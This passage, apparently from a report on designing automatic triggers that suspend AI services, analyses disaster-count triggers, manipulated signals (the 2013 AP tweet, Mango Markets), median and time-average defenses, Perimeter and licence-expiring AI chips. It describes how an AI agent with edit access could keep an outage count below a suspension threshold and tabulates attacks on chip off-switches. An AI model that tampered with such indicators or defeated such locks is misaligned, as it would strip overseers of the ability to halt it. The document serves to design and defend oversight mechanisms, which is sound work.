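The total also depends on which deaths count. Beven and colleagues attribute 35 deaths directly to Beryl's wind, rain and tornadoes. They list another 34 deaths as indirect, all in Texas, including 14 people who died from heat after the power failed. A trigger set at 50 would have fired on the combined total of 69 but not on the direct deaths alone. Other places probably had indirect deaths too but did not record them. If an AI-assisted attack brought down a power grid, many of the deaths would be indirect.

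Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, is a more extreme case. The official toll stood at 64 for months. In August 2018 the government raised it to 2,975, after researchers at George Washington University compared the number of deaths with the number expected without the storm. A trigger set at 100 deaths on the official toll would not have fired until eleven months after the hurricane.

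This method, which measures excess deaths, counts victims whose death certificates never mentioned the disaster. WHO used it to estimate that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. Some of the additional deaths were of people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. Excess deaths measure total harm better than certified deaths, but they take longer to estimate and do not show what killed each person.

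Poor countries are especially likely to undercount. Madhav and colleagues call it a "cruel irony" that the places most in need of a payout may lack the laboratories to confirm that they qualify. The pandemic bonds' confirmation requirement was meant to exclude unreliable cases, but it could also have delayed payouts to countries with too few tests.

### Who gains from a high or low count

Governments that reported deaths to WHO stood to receive money if the count rose. Madhav and colleagues raise the possibility that a government close to the threshold might relax its disease control or adopt half-hearted measures, but they give no example of either. The payments also gave governments little incentive to do so, since the 64 countries received an average of about $3 million each and an uncontrolled outbreak could cost them far more.

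A payout can also lead a country to test more people. That is good for public health but might set off the trigger without any increase in disease. An AI trigger based on incident reports would have this problem whenever companies improved their monitoring.

Governments often have stronger reasons to underreport than to overreport. South Africa faced travel bans in 2021 after its scientists identified the omicron variant of COVID-19. A payout of a few million dollars would hardly have compensated for the lost tourism.

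WHO had a potential conflict of interest because it advised on the triggers, published the figures behind them and was one of the agencies that could receive the money. There is no evidence that this affected its counts. Investors, who benefited from low counts, could not control them but may have influenced the contract. Madhav and colleagues think the growth test probably arose partly because investors wanted firm proof that an outbreak was still getting worse. Some critics suspected that the contract was made complex to avoid payouts, but the full loss to Class B investors is evidence against that.

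In 2022, an audit by New York's state comptroller found that the state health department had left about 4,100 COVID-19 deaths out of its public figures for nursing homes. The department had excluded residents who died after moving to a hospital, although the statewide total included them. A trigger based on deaths caused by AI would be vulnerable to the same kind of reclassification, which can lower a count without concealing any deaths.

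### Are strict triggers worth it?

After Beryl, Ahmed and Rambarran argued that the rigid trigger protected investors while Jamaica had to draw on its own emergency funds. They put the bond's cost at $10.5 million a year, or $42 million over its planned life. They wanted softer conditions alongside the numerical ones, such as an official declaration of emergency, which some of the World Bank's emergency loans already use. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) also reported concerns that the terms of such bonds might favor investors.

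Defenders of strict triggers emphasize speed. Ordinary insurance often takes months or years to pay because someone has to assess the damage. After Melissa, the bond paid out without anyone first having to document $8.8 billion of losses. A fixed rule also prevents arguments over how much the customer lost, and politicians cannot easily interfere with it during a crisis. Softer conditions would weaken these advantages. If a government could trigger its own payout by declaring an emergency, it would have a reason to declare one, and investors would charge more because they could no longer estimate the odds of a payout.

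The next bond is good evidence that investors trust the strict version. They had just lost the entire $150 million, yet in May 2026 the World Bank (2026) sold them a new $200 million bond for Jamaica, more than it had planned. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) counts 25 investors, up from 15 in 2024. They are also well paid, with a premium of 6.75 percent a year, or $13.5 million, against modeled average losses of 2.48 percent, or about $5 million. The modeled chance of any payout is 3.86 percent a year, or about 15 percent over four years.

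The two sides also disagree about what the bond is for. Jamaica has reserves, credit lines and other insurance for moderate disasters, and uses the bond for rare, extreme ones. According to Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection judged these other funds sufficient for Beryl. On that view, the bond should not have paid out. But the near miss at 960 mb weakens this defense, because a small change in the storm's path would have released money for much the same disaster.

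A more sensitive trigger would cost Jamaica more, because it would pay out more often. Another solution, as with the pandemic facility's cash fund, is to keep the strict rule and add a smaller, discretionary fund for the cases it misses. An AI trigger could similarly act automatically at a high threshold and leave officials free to intervene below it. If officials could also block the automatic step, the trigger would lose much of its speed.

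Catastrophe bonds have an advantage over most proposed AI triggers because investors agree to bear the cost of false trips in return for a premium. An AI company could similarly charge customers less for a service that a trigger may interrupt. Customers who could not tolerate an interruption would pay more, and the extra revenue could fund a fallback for them.

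## Faked signals in the 2013 AP tweet and Mango Markets

Someone who wants to set off a trigger can send it a false report or change the quantity it measures. In April 2013, hackers briefly sank US share prices with a false report of explosions at the White House. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of a crypto token and used the inflated price to take more than $100 million from the exchange Mango Markets.

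### Five minutes of false news

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Someone had earlier tried to trick AP staff into giving up their passwords, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Contemporary reports give this sequence, in Eastern time:

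- **1:07 p.m.:** The false tweet appears.
- **Within about two minutes:** The Dow Jones Industrial Average falls from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 percent.
- **1:12 p.m.:** AP announces that the tweet is false. The White House press secretary soon confirms that the president is fine.
- **About 1:22 p.m.:** Twitter suspends the account, after roughly 4,000 retweets.
- **1:45 p.m.:** The Dow is more than 120 points above the previous day's close.

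The times of the tweet and the suspension come from ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), and the 1:45 reading comes from an NPR report carried by the Arizona station KNAU (2013). Accounts differ on how fast the market fell and recovered. VOA reports that it fell within a couple of minutes and recovered equally quickly, while Newsday (2013) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 14 points and recovered in about five seconds. The 14-point drop was 0.9 percent, far below the 7 percent drop that halts the whole market.

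The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* blamed the fall on software that scans headlines and trades on them. The speed of the fall supports this, but people can also read a twelve-word tweet and sell within two minutes. Proof would require records of which orders came from such programs. Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) recalled that less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that a fake story on a hacked news site, spread by Twitter bots, would crash the market.

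The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, began looking into the episode.

### How the Mango Markets trade worked

Mango Markets ran on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. Customers could borrow against their holdings, and could borrow more when those holdings rose in value. Smart contracts cannot look up outside prices themselves, so Mango used a price oracle, a program that brings them onto the blockchain. The oracle averaged the prices on three other exchanges.

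Mango's own token, MNGO, traded thinly at about four cents. In January 2023 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued a trader named Avraham Eisenberg. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) allege these steps:

1. Eisenberg put $5 million into each of two anonymous Mango accounts. One account then bought contracts from the other that would gain or lose value with the price of 488 million MNGO tokens. At $0.0382 a token, the position was worth about $19 million.
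2. At 6:26 p.m. on October 11, he began buying MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle. In about 20 minutes he bought more than 4.5 million tokens, and the price reached $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 on the different exchanges.
3. The oracle's price rose from about $0.04 to $0.54. A gain of 50 cents on 488 million tokens gave the buying account a paper profit of roughly $245 million. The selling account lost as much on paper, but Eisenberg could lose only the $5 million he had put into it.
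4. He borrowed $114 million against the paper profit, which was nearly everything Mango had available, and moved it elsewhere. The SEC gives the amount as $116 million. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about two cents, leaving the loans almost without backing.

Eisenberg spent little to move the price compared with what he took. On one exchange, he spent about $75,000 on just over a million tokens. One of his orders there bought 25 tokens at $0.455 each, a trade of about $11 at more than eleven times the earlier price. Even if he had paid $0.91 for all 4.5 million tokens, they would have cost about $4.1 million. With both deposits, the total would be around $14 million, an eighth of what he took.

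Mango's token holders voted on October 13 to let him keep $47 million if he returned $67 million. They also agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation, but that did not bind prosecutors.

### A conviction overturned

Eisenberg acknowledged his part in the trade and called it legal. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). That ruling left the Justice Department free to seek a retrial on the commodities charges.

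The judge found that Eisenberg had made no false statements to Mango. The platform had no terms of service and measured the value of his collateral automatically. Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on December 22, 2025 they argued that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

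If the acquittal stands, the law may be a weak deterrent against people who manipulate an AI trigger by changing what it measures. Unlike hackers who report a fake blackout, someone who causes a real change in the indicator could argue, as Eisenberg did, that every reading was accurate. The argument has limits, because the court did not accept Mango's code as a justification for his trades on other exchanges, as WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out. An AI company could also forbid manipulation in its terms of service, but those terms would bind only its customers.

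### When faking a signal pays

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the trigger fires and has a probability *p* of making it fire. Moving the indicator costs *C*, and the expected punishment, the chance of being caught times the penalty, is *F*. The attacker's expected profit is *pG* − *C* − *F*, so the attack pays when

*pG* > *C* + *F*.

The same condition applies to suppressing a trigger, where *G* is the loss the attacker avoids by doing so. The attacker may be the system's own operator, if the operator wants to hide real harm.

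In a market, *C* depends mainly on how much money is available to trade against the attacker. Many crypto exchanges set prices with a pool of two currencies. If the pool holds *x* ether and *y* dollars, the price of one ether is *y*/*x*, and every trade must keep the product *xy* constant. Selling *s* ether into the pool multiplies the price by (*x*/(*x* + *s*))². *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) reproduced an attack with 50 ether that pushed the price from about $2,000 to $888.89, which is consistent with a pool of 100 ether. In a pool of 1,000 ether, the same sale would have lowered the price by only about 9 percent. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra (2020) with formally working out how deep a market must be to make such attacks unprofitable.

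Attackers may not need their own money. A flash loan lets someone borrow and repay money within a single blockchain transaction. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes an attacker who used one to push a token to almost two and a half times its normal price on the two exchanges that a lender relied on for prices. The attacker made about $635,000. Other platforms still showed the normal price, so comparing prices with them would have exposed the attack.

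Changing a physical indicator can be far more expensive than falsifying the data about it. In Virginia in July 2026, the loss of about 3,800 megawatts of load raised grid frequency by roughly 0.09 Hz. In proportion, an attacker would need to switch more than 8,000 megawatts of load to move it by 0.2 Hz. Altering the reading in an AI company's software would not require switching any load. An AI company therefore has to estimate *C* from the weakest point between the event and the trigger, which will often be a password.

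### Who might gain from an AI cutoff

Suppose a false trip suspends an AI service that earns $20 million a day, and the company needs three days to restore it. Several groups could benefit:

- **Rivals:** Customers might spend the $60 million elsewhere. A competitor that attracted a fifth of it would take in $12 million and might keep some of the customers.
- **Short sellers:** These investors profit when a share price falls. If the company's shares dropped 5 percent, a $200 million bet against them would gain $10 million.
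- **Hostile states:** A government could disrupt another country's hospitals and businesses without attacking them directly. It might accept costs that no commercial attacker would.
- **Criminals and other hackers:** If a bank defends its network with AI agents, a fake emergency that suspends them could be the first step of a break-in.

If faking the signal cost $1 million, the short seller would need a one-in-ten chance of success to break even, ignoring punishment. The Syrian group's motive in 2013 was probably political, so a cutoff could attract attackers even if nobody obviously stood to profit from it.

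The company can make an attack less attractive by lowering *G* instead of raising *C*. If a trigger only slows the service or moves customers to a good fallback, few switch to rivals and the share price may hardly move. A quick reset has the same effect. Severe triggers are the most tempting to fake, so they need the best data.

### What a median can and cannot stop

The most common defense is to combine several sources. Suppose five feeds estimate the number of households without power at 40,000, 45,000, 50,000, 55,000 and 60,000, and the trigger fires at two million. An attacker changes the lowest reading to 20 million. The average jumps to about four million, which fires the trigger, but the median (the middle reading) rises only to 55,000. If the attacker also changes the next-lowest reading, the median is still 60,000. A third false reading raises the median to 20 million and fires the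 trigger.

The attacker will choose the three feeds that are cheapest to corrupt. If corrupting the five feeds would cost $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $2 million and $5 million, *C* is $350,000. Making the most secure feed safer would not raise *C*, so the company should spend its money on the weakest feeds.

The company could instead require a different number of feeds to agree. If *k* of *n* feeds must pass the threshold, an attacker has to corrupt *k* of them to cause a false trip and *n* − *k* + 1 to suppress a real one. Requiring all five to agree makes false trips very hard to cause but lets an attacker suppress a real trip by corrupting one feed. With the median of five, the attacker has to corrupt three feeds in either case.

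Medians also protect against accidental errors. If each of five feeds has an independent 1 percent chance of a false high reading, three or more will be wrong together in about one check in 100,000. But using the median slows the response, because it cannot cross the threshold until a third feed has registered the emergency. If the feeds take 1, 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes to update, the trigger takes ten minutes.

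These benefits depend on the sources being independent. The AP tweet made share prices fall, and oil prices and US government bond yields also fell briefly, according to the Associated Press (2013). A trigger that required both a news report and a market fall would have counted the same false report twice. At Mango the sources were separate, but Eisenberg moved the price at all three. The median price would have been $0.45, compared with an average of about $0.50, and would still have given him a paper profit of around $200 million.

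If the service stops whenever the feeds disagree, an attacker who controls one feed can stop it. *ACon$^2$* (2022) warns of a similar weakness in using the spread of several prices to measure uncertainty, since the spread is easier to manipulate than the median and could produce false alarms.

### Averages, delays and signatures

A time-weighted average price uses readings from a whole period instead of only the latest reading. *Ormer* (2024) explains that the oracle needs to store only a running total. If *a*(*t*) is the sum of all prices up to time *t*, the average over the last *L* readings is (*a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − *L*))/*L*.

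If Mango's price had stood at $0.54 for 20 minutes and $0.04 before that, a 24-hour average would have risen only to about $0.047. A one-hour average would have reached $0.21, still enough for a paper profit of more than $80 million. A longer average forces the attacker to hold the false price for longer, while other traders have a strong incentive to sell at that price, which pushes it down. Even then, *ACon$^2$* notes, manipulators can cut their costs by colluding with miners, who decide which transactions enter the blockchain.

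A real disaster takes longer to show up in an average. If three million households lose power at once, a one-hour average passes two million after 40 minutes and a 24-hour average after 16 hours. A brief but absurd reading can also distort the average, so the company would need to cap individual values.

The 2026 experiment with 50 ether combined an average price with a circuit breaker that suspends the price feed when the current price moves too far from it. The average stayed close to the original price throughout the attack. This was a simple demonstration, though, and a patient attacker might move the price gradually. Suspending the feed also works better for a lender than for an AI trigger. A lender can refuse new loans until the price is clear, but a real catastrophe also moves an indicator sharply away from its average, so an AI trigger might lose its data during the event it is meant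 to detect.

A delay gives people time to disprove a false report. Ten minutes would have been enough in 2013, when AP corrected the report after five. But a delay would also let a real cyberattack continue for those ten minutes, and many false reports are harder to disprove than one of an explosion at the White House. A company could restrict its agents' most dangerous functions on the first alarm and suspend the service only after confirmation.

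Digital signatures add almost no delay, and they let the recipient check that data came from a particular sender and that nobody altered it on the way. They would not have helped in either case, because the hackers posted from AP's real account and the three exchanges reported real prices.

### When the AI can reach its own indicator

An AI system may be able to influence the indicator that controls it. Babcock and colleagues feared that an AI might tamper with its tripwires, and an outside indicator avoids this problem only if the AI cannot reach the data. Hiding the trigger conditions, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, would not stop an AI from changing the data by accident.

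An AI agent's access to the data behind a trigger matters more than its motive. Suppose a utility uses AI agents to sort outage reports and publish the number of households without power. An agent trying to clear its backlog might merge thousands of reports as duplicates and unintentionally keep the count below the threshold that triggers a suspension. An agent that wanted to avoid suspension could do the same with little effort, because it already has permission to edit the records.

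Taking the median of five feeds gives little protection if the five utilities compile them with the same model, because an error in how that model counts outages could affect every feed at once. The company needs at least three feeds that the model neither compiles nor can edit, or the feeds under its influence could determine the median. Electricity meters that report directly to a separate system would qualify, but a utility that relies on AI for its outage records might have to keep an older counting system running just for the trigger.

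## Dead-man switches, from Perimeter to expiring chip licences

A train's dead-man pedal lets the train run only while the driver presses it. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on without anyone having to report an emergency. Because a dead-man switch acts when a signal stops, it still works after a disaster has destroyed the sensor, the sender or the line between them. An alarm would fail in that case because it needs a message to get through.

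A harmless fault can trigger a dead-man switch just as a disaster would. For example, a broken wire, which would silence an alarm, sets off the switch. The switch can also fail to trip, since an unconscious driver may slump onto the pedal and hold it down. Many trains therefore also have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps responding to new prompts.

When a dead-man switch stops a train by mistake, the delay is usually a few minutes. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system applied similar logic to launching nuclear missiles, where nobody could undo a mistake. More recently, researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless they keep receiving new licences.

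### Perimeter's conditions

Soviet planners worried that a surprise attack could kill the country's leaders before they ordered retaliation. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a backup for sending that order. Command rockets would fly over the missile fields and transmit launch codes to the missiles below, bypassing any commanders and cables that the attack had destroyed.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the reported conditions for a launch:

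1. The national leaders send a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order and authorizes a reserve command post to issue one.
2. The reserve post confirms that nuclear explosions have occurred.
3. The reserve post establishes that it has lost the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

Loss of contact with the leaders was the dead-man condition. While they could still communicate, the decision was theirs, and they could choose not to retaliate. Loss of contact alone did not trigger a launch, so a cut cable in peacetime had no effect.

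Requiring two kinds of evidence makes a false trip much less likely. Suppose the sensors falsely report an explosion once in ten years, and contact with the leadership is down for ten hours a year. If the two faults are independent, they coincide about once in 9,000 years. They may not be independent, though, because an earthquake could shake the sensors and cut the cables at the same time.

Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, asked Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, whether an earthquake could trigger Perimeter. Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis, and that the trigger was a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure, which an earthquake would not produce. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, told Hines that the trigger was light,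 seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density. If any one of these was enough, an earthquake during a crisis might have set it off.

Keeping the system off in normal times leaves fewer chances for error, but a surprise attack may come before anyone has switched it on. The system would also be on when tensions were highest. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, warned that the risk of an accidental launch "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis".

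The Soviet military tested the rockets on November 13, 1984. US intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which at first looked like an ordinary exercise. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The second missile then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

### How automatic was it?

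Accounts differ on what people would have done once the conditions were met. In Blair's version, electronic devices detected the explosions and the loss of contact, then composed and transmitted the launch order. A small crew had to carry out certain mechanical procedures, but everything else was automatic. Kataev and Korobushin also described a trigger that needed no human decision after the leaders had activated it.

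General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, contradicted them. He recalled that the Soviet Union had explored automatic launch systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

A 1985 Central Committee document supports Danilevich. In it, the official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). The proposal included notifying the adversary, because a secret system would not deter an attack. Podvig concludes that the leadership never gave the idea enough support and that the system never operated automatically. Someone in the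 chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

Belyakov's complaint is probably better evidence than officials' memories from years later. Kataev told Hines that something was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but he was answering a question about the rockets, not the automatic trigger. But the document does not rule out a change after 1985, and Korobushin spoke in 1992 of an automatic system "in place". RAND, a US research organization, still treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

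The United States prepared for the same situation by relying more on people. Blair reports that US commanders traditionally had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same, but a US commander who found the evidence strange could wait before retaliating.

Perimeter is the closest precedent for taking drastic action automatically in response to signs of catastrophe. Although it required two kinds of evidence and activation by the leadership, at least some of the people responsible considered full automation too risky. An AI suspension can tolerate a higher error rate because the company can reverse it.

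### The false warning of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer at a Soviet command center reported that a satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States. It soon reported four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

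Petrov based his judgment on things the software did not take into account. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even at a tense time, and expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He also knew that the warning system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable.

Podvig considers it very unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular story claims, partly because the alarm had apparently passed up the whole chain of command automatically. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), there were at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's command center. Even if everyone at those levels had believed the alarm, the most drastic step would have been the preliminary command. On this account, Soviet leaders would have launched only after nuclear explosions on their own territory.

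Korobushin's account is less reassuring because he told Hines that the missile forces could launch before the first warhead landed. But he also said that the military did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. In 1983 there were no missiles for the radar to track. In both accounts, a satellite alarm alone was not supposed to be enough for a launch.

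The Petrov episode is good evidence that a person can catch an error by asking whether a reading makes sense. It gives little support for relying on one person, because nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. It also doesn't show how often people would dismiss a true alarm. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centers, and Podvig reports that only one obeyed. The others were right not to, but officers used to malfunctions might have ignored a genuine order too.

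Petrov also had a second source, the visual picture, and a few minutes to check it. A reviewer who sees only the number that set off an AI trigger has little basis for overruling the trigger.

### Chips that need permission to run

Someone trying to stop an AI system may not know where its chips are, and a chip in a shielded building without an internet connection cannot receive an order to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that stop by default when their licence expires. They would stop even if their owner ignored a government shutdown order.

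Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that Petrie calls security blocks. Every block would go through the same steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authorizer, such as a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with a secret private key. The result is a license that works only for that nonce.
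4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, much as a vigilance device's new prompts defeat a pedal held down by an object. Each nonce has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about one in 10²⁵.

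The public key can check a signature but cannot create one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret key. The attacker could try to disable the blocks instead, but each one also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as routing data or doing part of an addition. Removing a block breaks that task too.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

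### Attacks on the blocks

The main opponent in Petrie's analysis is a secret project with about $1 billion, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks. Petrie also considers governments, which might have helped design or manufacture the chips or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

| Attack | Proposed defense |
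|---|---|
| Using voltage changes or laser pulses to make a block skip its check | Thousands of separate blocks that run their checks at random times |
| Rewiring a block with an ion beam | Circuits too fine for most editing tools, placed right beside the circuits they control |
| Running software that avoids the blocks | Several blocks on every path through the chip, confirmed by an audit of the layout |
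| Exploiting a design flaw | Several independently designed types of block |
| Tampering during manufacture | Taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips |
| Forging licenses, perhaps with a quantum computer | Different cryptographic methods in different blocks, and some blocks that use none |

Having many blocks helps most against physical attacks, where the attacker has to repeat the work for each block. It does not help against a flaw that all the blocks share, because one attack could open all 10,000. Varying the blocks' designs therefore matters at least as much as adding more blocks, though it also makes more work for the chip's designers and auditors.

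### What researchers have built

Petrie's paper presents a design but reports no working chip. An earlier proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), would place a separate security processor beside the AI chip in a case that detects tampering. The processor could require a valid license for computations above a certain size, limit the size of training runs, or enforce new rules after a software update. The proposal aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

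The memo also suggests a more extreme dead-man switch, a small incendiary charge that could permanently disable the chip if someone opened the case. To stop an attacker from cutting the power first, the circuit that holds back the charge could need power, so that losing it would set off the charge. Batteries would cover ordinary interruptions, but a blackout that outlasted them might destroy the chips, which, like a missile launch, could not be reversed.

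A fuller report that Petrie co-wrote, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), says early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules are. An undated overview, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding that month. It also says the devices are not ready for deployment and lists no active projects.

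*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out another obstacle. When security is built into an AI chip, improving the security could mean delaying the whole chip or changing its supply chain, which the manufacturer has commercial reasons to avoid. Separate security hardware would avoid this conflict. Petrie's blocks take up little space and use standard components, but they would still complicate the chip's layout and need the support of leading chip designers.

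### Withholding renewal in a catastrophe

Petrie leaves open how the authorizer decides whether to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licenses as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. An automatic version could check an indicator before each signature. For example, the license server might sign only while fewer than two million households in a country are without power. Once outages reached that number, the chips would stop as their allowances ran out. The chips would need no new parts, because only the server would need the outage data.

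The server also needs a rule for when the household count stops arriving. If it stops signing licences, a broken data feed will stop every chip, but if it keeps signing, an attacker can prevent a cutoff by silencing the feed. A possible compromise, based on Perimeter's combination of conditions, is to stop signing only if the feed is silent and a second source, such as the grid's frequency, also indicates trouble.

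When the server stops signing licenses, each chip keeps running until its current license expires. If licenses last *L* hours and chips renew at evenly spread times, just as their old licenses expire, each chip has between zero and *L* hours left, with an average of *L*/2. That average is 30 minutes for an hourly license and 12 hours for a daily one. It would be three and a half days for the weekly cutoffs in Rosenfeld's circuit breaker proposal if they were licenses of this kind.

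These figures assume that the chips are busy. The allowance in Petrie's design is a number of operations, so a chip working at a tenth of its normal rate could run ten times as long before its license expired. The authorizer would also have to limit how many licenses a chip can collect in advance, since each one adds to the allowance.

### When renewal fails by mistake

Shorter licences make the switch trigger faster but require more renewals, any of which can fail. If an hourly renewal fails once in 100,000 tries, a chip stops by mistake about once every 11 years.

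If each of 100,000 chips fails independently about once in 11 years, about one chip stops each hour and the others can take over its work. If the failures come from a shared license server instead, all 100,000 chips stop together about once in 11 years. Identical protection settings similarly made Virginia's data centers disconnect together.

The blocks add another source of error. Having many of them makes an attack difficult but also makes the chip more likely to stop by accident. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting a valid license, the chip again fails about once in 100,000 renewals.

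Chips can guard against server outages by renewing their licences early. If a licence lasts *L* hours and the chip renews it every *R* hours, the chip always has between *L* − *R* and *L* hours left, and *L* − *R*/2 on average. A 24-hour licence renewed every hour would survive a 23-hour server outage. But the chip would also keep running for at least 23 hours if the server stopped signing because of a catastrophe. The chip cannot distinguish a broken server from a deliberate refusal, so the cutoff can never be faster than the longest outage the chip is built to survive.

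Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to leave time for repairing communications. Waiting for a license to expire would be far too slow against a cyberattack that takes minutes, and a company could stop such an attack faster by blocking requests to the model. Licenses would be more useful for enforcing a long halt to training, or for disabling stolen chips that nobody can reach.

Some of the proposed blocks also could not handle hourly licenses. The type that uses no cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals 50 of them. With roughly monthly licenses, up to half the bits would be exposed after five years. A thief who had recorded every exposed bit would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new license. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations at one guess per second would take about a year. With hourly licenses, all 10,000 bits could be exposed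 in just over eight days.

### Disasters that cut communications

An earthquake or a damaged cable could stop chips that had nothing to do with the emergency, just when hospitals or repair crews needed them. Long licenses help only if the chips keep their power, because in Petrie's design the usage allowance returns to zero whenever a chip is switched on. A chip that has lost power therefore needs a new license even if the old one had days left. After a regional blackout, a hospital could have electricity again but be unable to start its AI system because the network was still down.

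Petrie proposes sending the nonces and licenses by satellite or carrying them on storage devices. The nonces total only about 10 kilobytes, so capacity is not a problem, but a courier cannot keep up with hourly renewals. The authorizer could place an emergency license server in each region, though each extra server would hold a signing key that thieves could target.

A license that covered only particular models might do less harm than the basic design, which stops the whole chip, whatever it is running. Petrie suggests that future versions could work this way. The authorizer could then refuse the newest model but keep approving an older one as a fallback. The blocks would have to verify which model was running, which is harder than checking a signature.

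### The power of the key holders

Whoever controls the keys that sign chip licences can threaten to stop every chip that depends on them. If a data center earns $2 an hour from each of 100,000 chips, a refusal to renew their licences costs it $4.8 million a day. The key holder could demand money, or a government could use the threat in a trade dispute. Buyers in other countries would have good reason to choose a supplier whose chips have no such locks.

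Splitting the authority to sign licenses reduces the danger. If a license needs signatures from any three of five independent parties, the chips stop only when at least three refuse. Requiring all five signatures would give each party a veto, as it would with the data feeds for a trigger.

A thief who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses and defeat the switch. Losing the keys could be worse for the owners. Because the public keys are permanently built into each chip, the authorizer could not replace lost keys, and the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys). But an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken such modules whenever they got hold of one.

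### Chips without locks

A licence cannot stop a chip that was built without the blocks, including the chips already in use. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the blocks from a certain date, unlocked chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and about 6 percent after 40 months.

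The falling percentage is partly misleading, because the old chips do not become weaker. After 40 months the total would be 16 times as large, so 6 percent of it would equal all the computing power that existed at the start. Unless the old chips wore out or their owners retired them, they could still run any model they had run before. Chips from manufacturers that refused to add the blocks would add to this computing power.

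## Designing a trigger for an AI service, with numbers

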